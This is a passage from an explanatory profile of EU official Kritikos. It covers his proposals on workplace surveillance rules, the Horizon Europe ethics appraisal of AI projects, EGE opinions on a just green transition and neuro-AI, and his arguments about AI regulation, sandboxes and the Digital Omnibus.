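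The main difficulty is that an employer can consult workers, hear their objections and install the software anyway. Moore's co-determination would give workers a share in the decision, whereas Kritikos asked for participation "in different degrees of intensity". His version would be easier to introduce in countries without co-determination, but it would protect workers less. The AI Act requires even less, since employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system but do not need their agreement.

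Option 12 is a mandatory data protection impact assessment for workplace monitoring. The GDPR already requires such an assessment when data processing is likely to create a high risk for people, but the employer is the first to judge whether the risk is high. A warehouse that wants wristbands to measure how fast its staff work might decide that no assessment is necessary. If the assessment were mandatory, the warehouse would have to explain why it needs the data, whether a less intrusive method would do, and how it will limit the harm.

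The change would be smaller than it looks, because EU guidance already gives systematic monitoring of employees as an example that calls for an assessment. The employer would still write the assessment, and the GDPR does not require publication. But the AI Act leaves a gap here, since most private employers do not have to carry out its separate fundamental rights assessment. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) proposes annual impact assessments for software that manages workers, which would also catch problems that appear only after installation. The problem has also grown, since this kind of software began mainly with platform work, such as delivery apps, but is now spreading through traditional industries, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service study (2025).

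Option 26 is for legislators to consider a moratorium, or temporary halt, on certain monitoring tools. A moratorium suits a technology whose harms are plausible but poorly understood, because it gives researchers time to collect evidence. But it also delays any benefits, and it can become permanent if nobody sets a test for ending it. The index to *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* links this chapter to emotion recognition, the use of AI to infer feelings from a face or voice.

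The EU went further than a moratorium on that technology. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024) examines the legality of devices that track employees' concentration and emotional responses. The Act does not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, and it is unclear whether concentration counts as one.

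### The printed replies

The book ends with responses from four other people and a postscript by Kritikos. The respondents are Georgios Terzis, a communication scholar; Edward Dove, who works on health law; Patricia Leighton, who works on employment law; and an anonymous reviewer. Iphofen called the arrangement "a form of transparent peer review". He left the respondents free to criticise the book, promised to print both praise and criticism, and invited Kritikos to adjust his proposals in reply.

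The closing responses take up about a dozen pages. Judging by the index, they seem to cover the employee-centred approach, the logic of policy intervention, the cost of compliance, and the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules. The index's page numbers do not match the table of contents, so it does not reliably show who raised which subject. The cost of compliance is an obvious challenge to a plan with 40 parts, especially for small firms. The Brussels effect is relevant to a doubt Iphofen raised. He could easily see how the EU could adopt many of the options, but found it harder to see how other countries would commit to them when global corporations spread their work across borders.

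## What does he do at the Commission, and what does he now argue about AI rules?

Kritikos has two roles at the Commission. As a policy analyst in DG RTD, he works on ethics appraisal, the procedure for checking the ethics of EU-funded research, and focuses on projects that use AI. As Secretary of the EGE, he supports a group of experts who give independent advice. He also writes in his own name, mostly for Greek readers, and argues that well-designed rules on AI give Europe an advantage. The EU has meanwhile postponed several of its AI rules.

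### How an AI project goes through ethics appraisal

All applicants for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–2027, must complete the first step below. How far a project goes through the later steps depends on how risky it looks. Suppose several universities want to build software that analyses recordings of older people's speech for early signs of dementia.

1. The applicants assess the project themselves. They fill in a checklist of ethics issues and explain how they will deal with each one that applies. Here they would tick AI, personal data and research on humans.
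2. If the proposal does well enough on its science to be in line for funding, ethics experts screen it. They can clear it, attach conditions, or pass it on because it raises serious or complex issues. Health data from people who may struggle to give consent would probably count as serious.
3. A panel of experts then assesses the project in more depth. It might require the universities to compare error rates for people with different accents and to have a doctor review every result. It can also refuse clearance, in which case the project gets no money.
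4. The conditions go into the grant agreement, so the universities have to meet them to keep the grant.
5. During the project the Commission can carry out ethics checks. If nobody had tested the software on regional accents, it could demand that the universities do so. In a bad case it could end the grant.

Kritikos's March 2023 slides, *Ethical aspects of AI*, list several parts of this procedure that are specific to AI: a box in the checklist, sections in the guide to self-assessment and in the note on serious and complex issues, guidance on ethics by design, and checks on AI projects.

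The procedure fills a gap, because the AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research. Its weak point is that it relies on self-assessment, so experts who see only a written proposal may miss problems that the applicants have not noticed or would rather not mention. Kritikos had made a similar complaint about GMO approvals. Still, independent experts review proposals before they are funded, and later checks offer a second chance to find what the proposal left out.

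The Commission also defends ethics rules as good for the research itself. In a proposal quoted by Karatzas (2022), it calls strict rules on ethics and integrity "a prerequisite for achieving excellence". Kritikos now makes a similar argument that AI rules are good for business.

### His part in the procedure

It is hard to tell how much of this is Kritikos's work. The slides list four more planned guidance notes, on algorithmic bias and fairness, explainable and inclusive AI, ethics audits and checks, and ethics over the life of a project. They name no authors for these notes or for the existing guidance, so they are evidence that he presented the Commission's material, but not that he wrote it. His part in appointing the expert panels is also unclear, because the whole staff of the ethics review service shared that task under FP7.

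He gave the talk for TALOS, a University of Crete project on AI in the humanities and social sciences. By then he was back in DG RTD, about eighteen months before he became Secretary of the EGE.

Most of the talk described EU policy. He said the EU was aiming for "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI, where trustworthy means lawful, ethical and technically robust. He went through the four levels of risk in the proposed AI Act and seven requirements from the Commission's ethics guidelines, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. He also listed open problems, such as the many competing definitions of AI and the need for new ways to assess its risks. He had raised the problem of definitions in his 2019 briefing for the Parliament.

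### The Secretary and the experts

On its website the European Commission places the EGE within its Scientific Advice Mechanism, the system through which it gets advice from outside scientists.

Work on an opinion usually starts with a request from an EU institution. The group then reviews the literature, hears officials and outside experts, and develops its recommendations. Prainsack divided the labour as follows:

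| The members | The secretariat |
|---|---|
| Outside experts in law, philosophy, ethics, and the natural and social sciences | A team of Commission staff in DG RTD |
| Analyse the question and decide what to recommend | Coordinates the drafting and adoption of texts |
| Issue opinions and statements | Organises hearings and prepares briefings on existing policy |
| Advise the EU institutions independently | Acts as the link between the group and those institutions |

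The Secretary therefore formally has no say over the conclusions. But whoever organises the hearings and writes the background briefings can affect what the members hear and read before they decide. This is true of any secretariat, and it is a reason to publish the speaker lists and briefings.

Kritikos's thesis faulted the Commission for ignoring the EGE, and he now runs the office that connects the group to the Commission. The group covers a wider range of disciplines than it did then, but its members are still experts rather than representatives of the public.

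### Two EGE texts from 2026

The group published its opinion *Towards a Just Green Transition* on 11 February 2026. The Commission wanted guidance on moving away from fossil fuels without leaving anyone behind. According to ERA Portal Austria's *European Group on Ethics publishes Opinion* (2026), the concern is that both climate change and the measures against it can fall hardest on groups such as low-income communities and remote regions.

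The EGE recommended that policymakers consider five kinds of justice together. Prainsack, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *The Green Transition will be just*, explain them in a journal article that builds on the opinion:

- Distributional justice is about who gets the benefits and who bears the costs.
- Procedural justice is about who takes part in the decision.
- Recognitional justice is about whose identity, knowledge and way of life count.
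- Corrective justice is about repairing past harm.
- Transitional justice is about helping people through the change itself.

Sometimes all five favour the same people. When a region closes its coal mines quickly, the miners lose income, often had little say, and see their skills lose value. A large wind farm is a harder case. It may lower energy costs for many households but damage land that matters to a rural community, and other places may have a stronger claim because of past pollution. Prainsack and colleagues accept that the framework does not rank these claims, and argue that experts cannot settle such conflicts without public deliberation. They suggest periodic project reviews and sunset clauses so that a bad compromise does not become permanent.

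*The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, an article in an Italian public health journal, highlights another element of the opinion, the capability approach, which is a way of judging a policy by what people are able to do and be, not only by what they receive. For example, a subsidy for electric cars does little for someone who cannot drive.

The journal article lists Kritikos last among its twelve authors, with DG RTD as his affiliation. The other eleven had all served as members of the EGE. The article refers to "our recent Opinion", which does not distinguish the members from their Secretary. Its call for public deliberation fits the views in his thesis, but it is impossible to say which of the twelve contributed that point.

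The statement *Governing Neuro-AI*, published on 8 September 2026, deals with AI trained on recordings of the brain and nervous system (neurodata). According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the EGE wants regulators to look beyond individual devices to the whole infrastructure for collecting, processing and reusing such data.

For example, a rule about a headset that measures brain activity can protect the person wearing it. But a company could also combine recordings from thousands of wearers into a "brain foundation model", a large general model of brain signals, and other firms could use that model to draw conclusions about people who never provided any data.

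The group made five recommendations. The EU should protect both neurodata and the conclusions that companies draw from them, and ensure that brain foundation models are developed responsibly. It should protect people from disproportionate control where such data affect important decisions about them. It should also build public capacity to govern the infrastructure and check whether existing EU law is adequate. The third recommendation could matter for workplace monitoring, which Kritikos had proposed limiting in his 2023 book. The statement's effect would depend on details such as which decisions count as important.

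### Public money and European AI

Kritikos signs his newspaper columns as a researcher at ELIAMEP and an academic at the Brussels School of Governance, without mentioning the Commission. This makes clear that he is speaking for himself, but readers may not know that he works for the institution whose policy he is discussing.

Kritikos's column in *To Vima* on 23 November 2025, *Το ελληνικό επιχειρείν στην εποχή του Apply AI* (Κρητικός, 2025) (Greek business in the age of Apply AI), is about the Commission's strategy for getting companies and public bodies to use more AI. He wrote that fewer than 14% of European companies had used AI the year before. The strategy promotes an "AI first" approach, in which organisations consider AI whenever they decide how to solve a problem.

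He supported the strategy but set three conditions for it to work in Greece, all of which had to be met:

- Binding terms should tie the European funding to the use of AI developed in Europe by the wider public sector. Otherwise, he argued, member states would go on depending on foreign systems.
- Greece should deal with its shortage of skilled staff. Only 17% of its small and medium-sized firms had IT specialists.
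- Clear rules should make data available for applications that meet social needs, and should answer companies' fears of losing sensitive information.

The condition on funding is the most contentious. A large public buyer can give young European companies the steady income they need to improve their products. But a hospital that has to buy European may get a worse system or pay more, and international agreements on public procurement limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers. Kritikos also did not define "developed in Europe". A Greek company may sell an application that runs on an American model, and counting it as European would leave much of the dependence in place.

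The condition on skills is easier to defend, because a firm without IT staff will struggle with AI from any country.

### Sandboxes and the Greek law

In a *Ta Nea* column on 28 July 2026, Kritikos discussed the law that Greece had just adopted to apply the AI Act. *Η Ελλάδα απέναντι στην πρόκληση του AI Act* (Κρητικός, 2026) (Greece facing the challenge of the AI Act) focuses on one part of the law, the country's first regulatory sandbox for AI. In a sandbox, firms develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before they sell it.

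He argued that sandboxes are a way for firms and regulators to learn, not "zones of exemption" from the law. This is mostly right. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause, but the AI Act does give them some relief. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not pay fines under the Act for breaches in the sandbox. Participants can also reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, under strict conditions.

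Kritikos took his warnings from finance, where regulators first used sandboxes. In the United Kingdom, critics said small firms had limited access and the choice of participants was not transparent. In Singapore, some firms used the sandbox mainly for publicity, and stricter entry conditions followed. He gave no sources for either example, which is normal in a newspaper.

He also named two broader risks. One is regulatory capture, in which powerful firms gain too much influence over the authority that supervises them. A sandbox makes this easier because officials work closely with a few companies, perhaps for months. The other is the "exit problem". A firm that has tested its product with a regulator's help and a limited number of users may struggle once it has to meet every requirement and find customers on its own.

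The AI Act deals with some of this. Small firms get priority and usually pay nothing, and each participant receives a report that it can use to help show that its system complies, though the report does not guarantee approval. Capture is harder to prevent by law, and Kritikos relied on openness, regular evaluation and specialist staff to guard against it.

He concluded that sandboxes should remain the exception, because a country cannot govern AI through trial arrangements alone. Another reason is that close supervision takes a lot of staff time, so a regulator can offer it to only a few firms. Unless the lessons reach other firms too, the sandbox will mainly benefit those admitted to it.

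Greece has some time to prepare. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect the day before the column appeared moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm.

### Do rules help or hinder innovation?

Kritikos made his fullest case for regulation in July 2026, in a study by Mitrou, Assael and colleagues (2026) for the Greek think tank diaNEOsis on how AI can be ethical and lawful. He wrote the chapter's closing section, on regulation as a basis for socially sustainable innovation. This study does identify him as Secretary of the EGE.

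Kritikos argues that the GDPR and the AI Act cannot be the original cause of Europe's lag behind the United States and China in digital technology, because the lag predates both laws. He blames a fragmented digital market, many languages, low investment, the difficulty of keeping talented people and the lack of a coherent industrial policy.

He then argued that rules can become an advantage if they are proportionate and lawmakers consult widely when designing them. People use technology they trust, and more use produces more data, which improves the systems and leads to growth. Companies and governments also prefer suppliers that meet strong legal standards. But a serious failure can turn the public against a whole technology, as he thought had happened with facial recognition in many cities.

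The point about timing is sound, but it shows only that the laws did not start the gap, and they could still have widened it. The point about trust needs more evidence. Kritikos cited a survey in which 80% of EU citizens wanted careful regulation of AI even if it slowed development, and a diaNEOsis poll found that 90.3% of Greeks who had heard of AI wanted restrictions on its use. People evidently want rules, but these surveys do not show that people use a product more once the rules exist. Elsewhere in the study, Mitrou notes that AI is spreading at a frantic pace anyway.

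He also overstated the role of regulation in producing inventions. He wrote that techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide individuals, and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, would not exist without ethical and regulatory pressure. Concern about privacy did drive both, but researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere introduced differential privacy in 2006 and Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016, both before the GDPR applied.

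Critics argue that complying with the rules takes time and money that European firms need for building products. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness did much to strengthen this argument, although Draghi also blamed low investment and a fragmented market. A company with ten employees has to document a high-risk system much as a large one does, but has far less revenue to pay for the work. Rules meant to build trust can therefore favour the big firms that Kritikos wants Europe to depend on less.

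He argues that AI rules must be proportionate, which leaves open whether the AI Act is proportionate. Both sides of that debate could accept his principle and still disagree about every duty in the Act.

### The Digital Omnibus

That disagreement intensified in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. One part amends the AI Act, and the other covers data protection, online privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. Critics called the package deregulation, while supporters said it would remove needless obstacles. One of the Parliament's negotiators, quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, wanted to "make it easier to build AI in Europe".

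In the diaNEOsis study, Kritikos warned against deregulating "in the name of speed" and called it a strategic mistake to abandon ethical governance, though he did not mention the Omnibus by name. Mitrou was more direct, objecting that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment because, it said, one would take too long. This is a strong objection by Kritikos's standard, since he wanted lawmakers to study the social and environmental effects of rules in advance, and removing a safeguard has effects too.

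The AI part is now law. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July. The main changes to the timetable are these:

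| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law also tightens the rules by banning, from December 2026, AI that creates nude images of real people without their consent. The delay leaves the argument about innovation unresolved, because firms have not yet had to comply with most of the high-risk duties. So far, those duties can have held firms back only through the cost of preparing for them, and have had little chance to build the trust that Kritikos expects.

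The data part is still a proposal. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and they now have to negotiate with the Parliament. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data while making it easier to train AI. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Kritikos treated workers' right to see their data as essential in his book on workplace surveillance, and Uber drivers have used that right to defend themselves against the company.
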